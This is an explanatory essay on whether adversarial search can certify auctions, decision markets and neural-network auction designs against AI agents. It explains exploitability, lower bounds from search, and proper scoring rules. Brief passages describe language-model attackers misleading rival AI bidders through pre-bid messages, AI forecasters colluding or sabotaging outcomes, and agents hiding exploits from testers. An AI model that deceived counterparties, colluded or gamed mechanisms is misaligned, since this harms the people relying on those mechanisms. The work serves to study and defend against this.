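# Can adversarial testing certify incentive mechanisms against AI agents that search better than the testers?

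## What it means to test or to certify an incentive mechanism

An incentive mechanism is a set of rules that maps what its participants report or do to a decision and to payments. Examples include auctions, insurance contracts, tax codes and the formula by which a company pays its forecasters. The designer usually wants information that only the participants have, such as what an item is really worth to them, and sets the payments to reward honest reports. Often a participant can still earn more by shading a bid or inflating a claim. Testing a mechanism means having people or programs look for such departures from honesty before launch. The designer can also try to certify the mechanism by proving that no departure earns more than a stated amount, and that proof is called a certificate. The difference between testing and certification matters more when the participants are AI agents, because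 they may search for profitable departures more thoroughly than any tester did.

The definition of a mechanism comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described it as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2007). A participant's strategy is its complete plan for what to send and when. In a sealed-bid auction that plan is one number, while a trader in a day-long market might need thousands of orders, each depending on the ones before. In 1972 Hurwicz added the concept of incentive compatibility, which means that, under stated assumptions, no participant gains by departing from honest behaviour, where "honest" means doing what the designer intends.

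Most mechanisms in use are not incentive compatible, as *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) points out. By then, several large exchanges for online display advertising, including AppNexus, had switched to auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, which gives bidders a reason to bid less than their true value. Manipulable rules are often easier to explain, and the best-known incentive-compatible mechanism for selling many items at once requires a bid on every possible bundle. In some settings, a designer does better with a manipulable mechanism than with any incentive-compatible one if the participants cannot solve a hard computational problem, and does no worse if they can.

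Honesty can also be unattainable. The Nobel Prize text gives the example of a piano sale between two people who each know only their own valuation, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. A rule that sets the price halfway between their stated prices would complete every worthwhile trade if both told the truth, but the seller gains by overstating and the buyer by understating. In the best equilibrium, the piano is sold only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. As a result, 44 percent of worthwhile trades never happen, but these are the smallest ones and account for only about 16 percent of the total possible gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation does better.

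So a designer frequently starts from rules that somebody can manipulate, and wants to know by how much.

### One item, two payment rules

Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder, and a rival bids 6. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The honest bid of 10 wins but earns nothing, because the bidder pays the item's full value. A tester who tries 9 wins and earns 1. That is a real exploit, but a bid of 7 would have earned 3, and the gain approaches 4 as the bid falls toward 6. A tester who tried only 5 and 11 would have found no gain, because 5 loses the auction and 11 wins it at a loss.

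Exploitability is the most any participant could gain by departing from honest behaviour, over all strategies open to it. Write $S$ for the set of those strategies, $h$ for the honest one and $u(s)$ for the payoff from strategy $s$. Then for one participant in given circumstances

$$E = \sup_{s \in S}\,\bigl[u(s) - u(h)\bigr].$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no gain exceeds. The definition uses it instead of a maximum because a best strategy may not exist. In the example, $E$ is 4, but no bid gains the full 4. Honest behaviour is in $S$, so $E$ is never negative. A mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when $E$ is zero for every participant in every circumstance that the assumptions allow.

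A tester tries some subset $T$ of the strategies. Everything in $T$ is also in $S$, and therefore

$$\sup_{s \in T}\,\bigl[u(s) - u(h)\bigr] \;\le\; E.$$

The size of $T$ does not help by itself, because a million different bids above 10 would turn up no gain in this auction. The largest gain a search finds is a lower bound on the true exploitability.

$E$ also depends on what everyone else does. Against a rival who bids 0, the same bidder could gain almost 10. A designer may care about the worst case over all rivals or the average over the rivals it expects, and the two can differ greatly. Auction researchers, including those who train neural networks to design auctions, call exploitability at a given set of valuations "regret".

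In 1961 William Vickrey, then at Columbia University, proposed an auction in which the highest bidder still wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* presents this change as a way to end the guessing game. The bidder who honestly bids 10 now wins, pays 6 and earns 4. Any other bid above 6 wins at the same price, and any bid below 6 loses and earns nothing. The argument works for any highest rival bid, written $p$ as in the short proof in Brown University's *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025). If $p$ is below 10, the honest bidder wins and earns $10 - p$. A different bid can't lower $p$, so it can only leave the payoff unchanged or lose the item. If $p$ is above 10, the honest bidder earns zero and could win only by paying more than the item is worth. If $p$ is exactly 10, winning and losing both earn zero. The same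 reasoning applies to any other valuation.

The argument proves this without anyone having to try a bid. It is a certificate, meaning a proven upper bound on exploitability (here zero) stated with the assumptions under which it holds.

The proof covers only a bidder acting alone. Suppose instead that the rival, whose own valuation is 6, agrees to bid 0 in exchange for a share of the proceeds. The winner then pays nothing instead of 6. Balcan and colleagues list further cases in which honest bidding stops being the best strategy in textbook auctions, such as when bidders must spend effort to work out their own valuations, or when buyers of supplies use the bids from one year's auction to set the terms of a later one. Each case involves something a participant can do that the proof did not model. A tester who only varies bids will miss these actions too, including bribing a rival.

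### How far short a search can fall

Even within the model, an orderly search can miss all of the available gain. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which a bidder in a first-price auction values the item at 1 and does not know which of four bids the rival will make. The tester tries five evenly spaced bids: 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. If the rival's possible bids are also evenly spaced (⅕, ⅖, ⅗ and ⅘), the search does fairly well, finding a best average gain of 0.25 when the true maximum is 0.30. If the rival's possible bids all lie between 31/40 and 34/40, the tester's bids up to ¾ always lose and the bid of 1 wins at no profit. The tester therefore finds a gain of exactly zero, although a bid just above 34/40 would earn almost 0.15. Repeating the campaign, meaning one complete, independent run of the testing procedure, does not help, because the same five bids give the same result.

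Researchers who build game-playing programs face this problem constantly, though they apply the word exploitability to a player's strategy rather than to a set of rules. *ApproxED* (2023) defines it as how much players can benefit from unilaterally changing their strategy. If the starting strategy is honest behaviour, this is the same kind of quantity as the exploitability of a set of rules. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues ran two searches against very simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate, so theirs is one of the few studies that show how much a search missed. Against a player who always calls, a search that learned its own exploits found 69 percent of the true figure, and a search built on a poker rule of thumb found 99 percent. Against a player who acts at random, the learned search found 99 percent and the rule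 of thumb 64.6 percent, so either search would have looked thorough if tested only against the player it did better against.

Nobody knows the true figure for stronger players. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), agents trained to exploit Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker, won an average of about 1 unit a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The paper interprets the fall as a sign that Solly became harder to exploit, which is reasonable, but it also calls its figure a lower bound because an optimal exploiter might do better. Winnings would also fall if Solly's remaining weaknesses had moved to places where this kind of agent does not search.

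### Wider searches

Adversarial search is any organised attempt by people, programs or language models to find profitable departures. Three ways of widening the search come up often, and each adds something that a grid of bids lacks.

Population search keeps many strategies at once, varies them and retains the best or the most different. Its usual advantage is variety. The archive in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) holds the best solution found for each type of behaviour, and when it is full, a sufficiently new behaviour replaces one of the two most similar entries. An odd strategy can therefore survive even if it earns little now. Keeping such strategies is useful because they serve as stepping stones, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues for attacks on language models. There, the search takes an attack that works in one category and rewrites it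 for another. But a more varied search doesn't necessarily find more loopholes. On one benchmark of real regulations, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found that a population search recovered 53.44 percent of the known loopholes and a trained model 61.25 percent on the same budget.

Language-model red teams add moves that nobody wrote down in advance. A conventional stress test draws its shocks from a fixed distribution, whereas a language model can respond to the content of a news item or invent a rumour campaign. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026), on digital tokens meant to hold a steady price, lists this inventiveness among the advantages, along with a written record of the attacker's reasoning. It also reports that such agents are slow and expensive. Its large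 experiments use less expensive imitations of them, and it leaves a direct comparison with ordinary stress tests to future work.

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper demonstration. In four economic games, a language model kept and mutated a small pool of strategies, selecting among them by profit alone. One game was a first-price auction with two bidders who each valued the item at 30 and could exchange messages before bidding. Search raised the attacker's average profit from 4.45 to 27.35 against Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, and from 7.62 to 16.80 against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The extra profit came from what the attacker wrote to its rival before bidding, so a tester who varied only the bids would have missed most of it. However, the experiment measured how easily messages could mislead the rival bidder, because a rival that ignored them would have lost nothing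 to them under the same auction rule.

An exploit bounty pays people only if they report a working exploit to the mechanism's owner. It attracts searchers the owner did not choose, who may have tools and knowledge the owner lacks. Whether the best searchers report an exploit depends on how much they could gain by not reporting it.

None of these methods changes the inequality. They enlarge $T$, perhaps enormously, and leave the result a lower bound.

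A designer who wants more than that has three other options. The first is to prove that the mechanism is incentive compatible as it stands, as in the second-price auction. The second is conservative restriction, which limits the mechanism to a class, or its users to a set of actions, for which good incentives can be proven. The third is staged deployment, in which the operator raises the stakes step by step and monitors use, so that an exploit shows up while it can still do little damage.

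### When a search does certify

The inequality becomes an equality when $T$ is all of $S$. Suppose bids and valuations in the second-price auction are limited to whole dollars from 0 to 10, and ties go to the rival. With two bidders there are 11 valuations, 11 bids and 11 rival bids, or 1,331 combinations. A computer can check every one, and finding no gain would prove the mechanism incentive compatible as surely as the written argument did. But with ten bidders the count rises to about 285 billion. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points, which Timbers and colleagues cite as the reason nobody computes its exploitability directly.

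A search that skips most strategies can still certify a mechanism if someone proves what the skipped strategies can achieve. In the ten-bidder auction, only the highest rival bid affects a bidder's payoff, so the original 1,331 checks are enough. This reduction is a small theorem, and without it the 1,331 checks would be only a sample of the possible cases.

Balcan and colleagues prove a theorem of this sort for auctions with a continuous range of bids. A bidder's payoff jumps where its bid overtakes a rival's and changes only gradually in between. If few of the jumps fall close together, the best point on a fine grid cannot lie far below the true best, and the theorem bounds the shortfall. This condition excludes the bunched bids in their example, and they show that it holds with high probability when rivals' valuations are not too concentrated. For a single-item first-price auction, the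 remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of sampled rivals. Search therefore yields a certificate here, but it covers only the average gain against rivals who report honestly and whose valuations are independent draws from the distribution that the designer sampled. It does not bound the worst case over rivals, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that no sample from a distribution can measure that.

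When participants can write free text, run code or act over many rounds, a designer will seldom have complete coverage or a theorem about the gaps. The designer must then compare how well the testers and the participants can search. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) reach the same point about tests of AI systems' capabilities in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that these tests can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. They cite a benchmark of software flaws on which GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, at first exploited 5 percent of one class of flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent at a single attempt. They accept that a test that finds no problems can support a claim of safety against misuse, but only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding threats.

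For mechanisms, the condition is that the testers search at least as well as any future user. If they do, their failure to find an exploit is some reason to expect that users will fail too. But users that are AI agents may search better than the testers and reach strategies outside $T$ that the testers do not, and $E$ is a supremum over everything the users can reach. What does a search that finds no exploit show if the users search better than the testers?

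## Forecasters whose forecasts decide what is done

A company choosing between solar and wind power could ask forecasters how likely each is to make a profit, and then build whichever has the better forecast. When the forecasters trade on their predictions in a separate market for each option, economists call this a decision market. Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999. These markets are simple enough that anyone can work out the best exploit by hand and so see what a given search missed.

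A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster based on its forecast and the observed outcome. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can never expect to earn more by misreporting its belief, and strictly proper if it would always expect to earn less. A flat fee of $5 is proper, but it gives forecasters no reason to be accurate.

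One strictly proper rule pays 1 minus the squared error. Write $r$ for the reported probability of success, and let $y$ be 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, so that the payment is $1-(r-y)^2$. If the true probability is $q$, the average payment is

$$1 - q(1-q) - (r-q)^2.$$

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when $r$ equals $q$. The middle term is a penalty for uncertainty that applies even to an honest forecaster, and it is largest when $q$ is one half. This penalty does no harm in ordinary forecasting, because the forecaster cannot influence which event it must predict, but in a decision market it can.

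### An exploit that a local search misses

Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1, and one forecaster knows both probabilities. The company takes the option with the higher forecast. It can score only the forecast for that option, because nobody will see how the other would have turned out. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the company takes A and the forecaster earns 0.76 on average. If the forecaster instead reports A at 0.05 and B truthfully at 0.1, the company takes B and the forecaster earns 0.91 on average.

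The gain is 0.15, and no other lie gains more, so this is the exploitability at these probabilities. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false report on A because the company never checks it, and the company ends up with a project that has a 90% chance of failing. The gain approaches its upper limit of 0.25 when A has an even chance of succeeding and B is almost certain to fail.

A tester might start from honest reports and adjust them a little at a time, keeping any change that raises the payment. This local search finds no profitable lie, because moving the report on A lowers the payment and moving the report on B has no effect until B overtakes A. That requires at least one of the reports to move by 0.25. Some searches also accept changes that leave the payment the same, which lets the report on B drift upward. These searches still fail if their steps are smaller than about 0.11, because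 the report on A stays at 0.6 and every profitable lie puts it below 0.487.

Random guessing does much better. A pair of reports is profitable if the report on B is higher than the report on A but below about 0.487, where the error on B cancels the gain. If the tester draws both reports uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of a profitable pair is $0.487^2/2$, or about 12 percent. In twenty draws, the tester has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one.

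But that success depends on there being only two options. Suppose the company had ten options, A with a success probability of 0.6 and nine others with 0.1. A lie would then be profitable only if all ten reports fell below 0.487 and A's was not the highest, which happens about once in 1,500 random draws. With thirty options (A and twenty-nine at 0.1), it happens about once in 2.4 billion. Yet the exploit, reporting A near zero and the rest truthfully, is no harder to think of than before. A tester could make a million random attempts on the thirty-option version and find nothing, while an agent that reasoned about the rule could find the exploit on its first try.

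Hanson's markets pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast and cancel all trades on the options that the company does not take. Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this gives traders a reason to lie, and Chen and colleagues give an example. The market puts solar's chance of profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company builds wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast has not changed. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. So a trader can profit by steering the company toward the option whose market forecast is most wrong.

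### Taking every option with some probability

Othman and Sandholm also proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix this for a lone forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues repaired the rule by having the company choose an option at random. Every option has a positive probability of being chosen, which may depend on the forecasts, and the company divides the score by the chosen option's probability.

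Let $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ be the probabilities of taking A and B. Let $s_A$ be the average score that the report on A would earn if the company always took A, and likewise $s_B$. The forecaster's average payment is then

$$\phi_A\,\frac{s_A}{\phi_A} + \phi_B\,\frac{s_B}{\phi_B} = s_A + s_B.$$

The forecaster can still shift the probabilities but gains nothing by doing so, because they cancel. That leaves two separate strictly proper scores. Honest reporting earns the most on each, for a total of 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 in the example. This certifies that exploitability is zero for any number of options, including the thirty-option case where random search failed.

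Chen and colleagues also show that a decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the company will never take, they expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) paid simulated learning agents by the repaired rule in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, and the agents learned to pool what each knew into decisions.

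The repair lowers the company's chance of success and exposes it to large payments. If the company takes the option with the better forecast 99 percent of the time, its chance of success falls only from 0.6 to 0.595. But in the other 1 percent of cases, when it takes B, it owes an honest forecaster 19 if the project succeeds and 99 if it fails, whereas the original score never exceeds 1. Cutting the probability of taking B to one in a million makes the loss in success negligible but raises the largest payment to almost a million. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party.

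The other problem is harder to protect against, because the company must really be willing to take the worse option. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. The proof requires only that forecasters believe the company will do it, but if they expect the company to back out, the original exploit works again.

### Taking the best option every time

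A decision maker who will not randomise can still get honest advice, but on fewer questions. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends one option and forecasts its outcome, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. They prove that a proper rule can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest about which option is best and its expected benefit, but about nothing else in the outcome. Rewarding the expert for predicting the spread of possible outcomes, for example, would tempt them to recommend whichever option has the most predictable outcome.

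All the rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next one costs more than they think it is worth, so the number bought shows how much benefit they expect from the project.

In the example, a small change to the score, paying 1 extra whenever the chosen project succeeds, has the same effect. An honest forecast then earns $1+q^2$ on average, which is 1.36 if the company takes A and 1.01 if it takes B. The lie that used to gain 0.15 now loses 0.35. The company never has to take the worse option, and no payment exceeds 2.

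This works because the company can say what success is worth. Where many things matter, the principal has to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers too difficult in many settings. The result also restricts markets. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when several experts hold information of unknown kinds, none of them may profit from the project's failure, so the market must forbid short-selling (betting that a share will lose value). The market also cannot pay experts according to how far they change the principal's mind, which is how prediction markets pay them.

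Hudson avoids valuing outcomes by making at least two AI predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments sum to zero. The principal takes the option with the best forecast that any predictor has given. Suppose two predictors both know that the true probability of success is 0.6 for option A and 0.1 for option B. If one understates A at 0.05, the other's honest forecast of 0.6 still selects A, and the predictor that lied loses about 0.30. A predictor could change the decision by raising its forecast for B above 0.6, but it would lose at least 0.25. A predictor gains nothing just by steering the principal toward a more predictable option, because that raises both scores equally.

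Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor gains by being the only one to depart from it, and that the principal takes the best option in every equilibrium. He also proves that among rules that treat all options alike, all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The principal must still observe the real outcome, unlike in peer prediction, which scores reports against other reports.

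The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If only one does, it can gain by misreporting, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose its rival sincerely forecasts 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. If the informed predictor is honest, the principal chooses A and the informed predictor wins by 0.09, the square of the rival's error. If it instead reports 0.3 for A, the rival's 0.5 for B becomes the highest forecast, so the principal chooses B and the informed predictor wins by 0.16. As in the solar and wind market, the predictor that knows more than the others has the advantage.

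Hudson leaves the theory of unequal information to future work but tests it in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. He trained predictors on their own accuracy and let the training account for how forecasts affected the decision. They became more accurate about the options the principal took, but their accuracy across all options rose early and then fell sharply, and the principal's benefit stopped growing. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising, even when the two competing forecasts differed.

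Training of this kind is a local search, yet it found the manipulation that a local search misses in the example above. This is probably because Hudson's simulated principal chose with probabilities that varied smoothly with the forecasts. A forecaster who slightly understates how good an option is then makes the principal slightly less likely to choose it, while losing almost no accuracy. The same search can therefore succeed or fail depending on how the tester models the principal's decision.

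### Forecasters with other interests and other powers

All of these proofs assume that forecasters care only about their scores. Suppose the forecaster owns part of the firm that would build B, and receives a private benefit $w$ whenever the company takes B. Under the randomised rule with a 99 percent choice, the forecaster can make B the favoured option with the smallest loss of score by reporting A just below 0.35 and B just above it. This lowers the expected score by $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$ and raises the chance of B by 0.98. Lying therefore benefits the forecaster once $w$ exceeds about 0.128, which is less than a tenth of what an honest forecaster earns, and the gain then grows with $w$ without limit. Under the success bonus, the threshold is 0.35.

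Testing more reports would not reveal this exploit, because $w$ appears nowhere in the rules. The company could multiply every payment by ten, which would also multiply the threshold by ten, but to choose a large enough multiple it would need to know roughly how large the outside stakes are. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes paying experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests. In the example, the company would pay the forecaster $w$ whenever it took A, which would make the forecaster indifferent between the options only if the company had the right figure for $w$. An AI agent that trades in other markets could acquire a new stake after the company has fixed the payments.

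Collusion makes the problem worse for zero-sum scoring. If two predictors both benefit from B, each can report A at 0.05 and B at 0.1. Their scores are then equal, so each receives zero, as it would if both were honest. Any shared benefit, however small, therefore makes lying worthwhile. Either could break the agreement by reporting A honestly, which would earn it about 0.30 but forfeit its benefit from B. Without enforcement, the agreement is stable only if the benefit to each exceeds about 0.30. Copies of a single AI model that reason alike may collude without an agreement.

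Collusion achieves much less when the predictors have nothing at stake but their scores, as both of the following arguments assume. One honest predictor that knows the true probabilities always scores at least the average, and because the payments sum to zero, the others cannot gain as a group. Hudson also considers a principal who averages the forecasts, and proves that the principal chooses the best option in any equilibrium that no group of predictors can improve on.

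A forecaster may also be able to affect the outcome. Under the randomised rule, one that can sabotage either project at no cost earns more by reporting zero for both and making sure the chosen one fails (2 on average) than by reporting honestly (1.67). The success bonus removes this incentive to sabotage, because success now pays more than failure, but it also rewards a forecaster that can falsify the record of success. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) analyses a market in which two traders can each take costly actions that influence the event they are betting on.

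Two further problems can arise even without an outside stake or sabotage. First, Chen and colleagues' proof for markets covers only traders who think about one forecast at a time. A trader who plans ahead may post a false forecast, wait for others to follow it, and then collect the reward for correcting them. Second, the list of options can be too coarse, as in Hudson's example of a professor who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A forecaster can predict that the professor will dislike the meal, which leads the professor to order something cheap and makes the forecast come true.

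### Experiments and live trials

People do not always exploit these openings. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) recruited online workers to trade on two urns, each holding 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. The traders knew the contents. A simulated decision maker did not, and used the market prices to choose an urn, with the goal of drawing a black ball. The study compared four decision rules: choosing the urn with the higher price, favouring it with a probability that rose with the price gap, choosing at random, and drawing from both. Each participant traded for eight rounds under one rule.

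Traders manipulated prices only when they traded alone, could move prices far enough, and knew that the decision would follow the prices exactly or almost exactly. A plausible explanation for the first condition is that a second trader might push the price back, leaving the manipulator to be paid on a false forecast. The randomised decision produced more wrong choices than the deterministic one, as one would expect if there was little manipulation for it to prevent.

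This is good evidence about casual traders. Sessions lasted around 15 minutes and paid about $2.50 on average, nearly half of the potential participants failed a test of the rules, and nobody had a stake in which urn the decision maker chose. The results may not hold for an agent that can calculate the best lie, predict the other trader and repeat the attempt across thousands of markets.

Evidence on traders with an outside stake is mixed. Teschner and colleagues cite an experiment by Hanson and others in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. But in the laboratory markets of *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), manipulators misled people who relied on the prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were in the market, and that the mere possibility of manipulation led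 them to worse policies even when nobody was manipulating. A certificate that managers believed could therefore be useful even when nobody was attempting an exploit.

The blockchain organisation Optimism ran a live trial of futarchy, a form of governance in which decision markets choose policies, from March to June 2025. The trial was used to choose which five of 22 projects would each receive a grant of 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. Forecasters used play money to predict how much each project would increase the deposits on Optimism's family of networks if it received a grant. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten sign-ups.

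The forecasts were far too high. Those for the five winners add up to about $239 million, while a commenter on the findings put the actual increase at about $31 million. Optimism's list of possible causes includes strategic voting to influence the grants, the use of play money, which meant that forecasters lost no real money by inflating a forecast, and a starting value of 50 million play tokens that may have anchored the predictions. The trial cannot separate these causes. A small manipulation could have changed which project received the last grant, because the projects in fifth and sixth place both had forecasts of $41.2 million after rounding, and only the fifth was funded.

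The market nevertheless chose reasonably well. A council of reviewers picked five projects from the same 22, and two of its choices matched the market's. Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the market's selection than in the council's. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to a single outlier, which the council had ranked sixth and narrowly missed selecting. The market also chose the worst performer in either group. Even accurate forecasts would have favoured projects that were going to grow anyway over those that a grant would help most.

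In the discussion of Optimism's *Futarchy experiment*, a participant warned about manipulation, and the organisers answered that they were deliberately starting small and with play tokens. This staged deployment limited the damage an exploit could do. But play money also changed the incentives under test, so the trial provides little evidence of how traders would behave with real money at risk.

Proposers, as well as traders, can be a threat. The post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines markets that approve a proposal if traders expect it to raise a token's price. It describes how a proposer can push up the token's price conditional on approval without creating matching value for its holders. Some defences need human reviewers to screen proposals, and the post concludes that a robust version of such a market cannot at present be both open to everyone and fully automatic.

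## Auctions designed by neural networks

Researchers have tried search, certificates and conservative restriction on the same auction problem, so the three approaches can be compared directly. A seller offers several items and wants the auction that earns the most money without giving any bidder a reason to lie. Roger Myerson solved the problem for a single item in 1981. Nobody knows the best auction even for two items and two bidders, as You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*.

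In 2019 Paul Dütting and colleagues proposed using a neural network to learn such an auction. Their network, RegretNet, takes in every bidder's bid on every item and outputs the probability that each bidder receives each item and what each bidder pays. Its structure ensures that it never allocates the same item twice and that an honest bidder never pays more than the expected value of what it receives. But the structure does not make honest bidding the best strategy, so the network has to learn that property in training.

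Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, describe how the training works. The network adjusts its weights to minimise

$$-\sum_i p_i + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\hat r_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Bigl(\sum_i \hat r_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is bidder $i$'s payment and $\hat r_i$ is its estimated regret, the most it could gain by lying while the other bids stay fixed. The multipliers $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ grow during training, so regret becomes steadily more expensive.

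Computing regret exactly would mean checking every lie. With 1,000 possible bids per item and ten items, a bidder has $10^{30}$ possible reports. RegretNet instead starts from a random report $b$ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff fastest:

$$b \leftarrow b + \gamma\,\nabla_b\, u_i\bigl(v_i, (b, v_{-i})\bigr).$$

Here $v_i$ is the items' true value to the bidder, $v_{-i}$ is what the others bid, $u_i$ is the bidder's payoff and $\gamma$ sets the step size. The procedure moves any bid that leaves the permitted range back into it. It runs from many random starts and keeps the largest gain.

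Three later networks also estimate regret by searching for profitable lies. ALGnet trains a second network to produce the lies. RegretFormer comes from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022). CITransNet, from *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* (2022), also takes in background information about the bidders and items. The regret figures for all four networks are lower bounds, because the search may miss more profitable lies. The revenue figures assume honest bids, so they depend on the regret figures being accurate. If a network overcharged honest bidders and the search missed a lie that would benefit them, the network would appear to combine high revenue with low regret.

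### The same network under different searches

You et al. measured the regret of three of the networks, trained for three bidders and ten items, using each of the three networks' search settings in turn. Each bidder's value for each item was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

| Search settings | Step size | Random starts | Steps per start | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
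|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00162 | 0.00478 | 0.01059 |
| ALGnet's | 0.001 | 300 | 300 | 0.00040 | 0.00156 | 0.14402 |
| RegretFormer's | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00155 | 0.00389 | 0.00517 |

This comparison excludes CITransNet because its bidders' valuations follow a different distribution. CITransNet's own search uses 100 starts, 200 steps and a step size of 0.001.

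RegretFormer's measured regret was 0.00517 under its own search settings and 0.144 under ALGnet's, 28 times as much. More computation does not explain the difference, because a search with RegretNet's settings found only 0.0106 despite allowing two million steps, more than twenty times as many as ALGnet's. You et al. attribute the difference to ALGnet's smaller step size, which is plausible because large steps can jump back and forth over a narrow peak. But when the network tested was RegretNet, ALGnet's settings found only a quarter of the regret that RegretNet's own settings had found, so no single group of settings did best on every network.

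A search that takes small steps also needs many of them. At a step size of 0.001, a hundred steps move a bid by only a tenth of the average slope along its path. When You and colleagues ran ALGnet's search from 300 starts, it found a regret of 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300 (ALGnet's default), 0.00463 after 1,000, and 0.00467 after 2,000, which is 33 times the figure at 100 steps. With five bidders, the most thorough search took 216.9 hours and found a regret of 0.00524, while a three-hour search had found 0.00015.

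You et al. use the term "true regret" for the value at which the search levels off. In the ten-item auctions, however, this value is only the highest regret their searches had found. RegretFormer's measured regret rose again, to 0.366, when they tried a better search, and nobody has shown that this is the maximum.

Checking every combination of bids, on a grid with a spacing of 0.001, was feasible only with two items. In that setting, ALGnet's original search missed almost nothing. With two bidders, it found 0.00071, against 0.00072 for the full grid. The ten-item results show that such a check on a small auction reveals little about a larger one.

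### Lying about one item at a time

You et al. start the better search by trying 1,000 bids on one item at a time, keeping the bids on all other items honest. For ten items this takes 10,000 trials per bidder, instead of the $10^{30}$ needed to try every combination. Like any search result, the largest gain found this way is a lower bound on the true regret.

The bound can show that an estimate is too low, but not that it is high enough, because the best lie may involve several items. In the auction with three bidders and ten items, the bound for ALGnet was 0.00217, above the 0.00156 that ALGnet's own search had found, so that search had missed a more profitable lie about a single item.

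You and colleagues also add up the most a bidder can gain by lying about each item alone. In the same auction this item-wise sum is 0.00628, above the 0.00473 that their best-guided search found, and they recommend it as a quick approximation. But the sum can be lower than the true regret. Suppose a network charges a bidder 0.5 less for the same items when its bids on two of them both fall below 0.2, and lying about one item alone gains nothing. The item-wise sum is then zero, but a bidder who lowers both bids gains 0.5. You and colleagues prove only that the sum never exceeds the true regret multiplied by the number of items, which sets no upper limit on the true regret.

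They accept that the sum can fall far short, but expect this only in networks that badly violate incentive compatibility. So a tester who does not yet know whether a network is that bad cannot rely on the sum.

The single-item lies are most useful as starting points. The guided search starts from each of them and from their combination, adds random starts if needed, and then climbs as before. With five bidders and ten items, it matched the result of the 217-hour search in 1.2 hours. It found no more than the original search in RegretNet with three bidders, but in one CITransNet auction it raised the measured regret twentyfold, from 0.00024 to 0.00482.

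RegretFormer's reported revenue was 6.18, against 5.54 for RegretNet, and You and colleagues conclude that the difference probably came from sacrificing incentive compatibility. They improved the search with a simple idea about where to start it, which a bidder could have had before any tester did.

### Computing regret exactly

Curry and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation of the exact maximum regret at a chosen set of valuations. Their networks consist mainly of units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the payoff is simple enough for standard optimisation methods to find the best lie.

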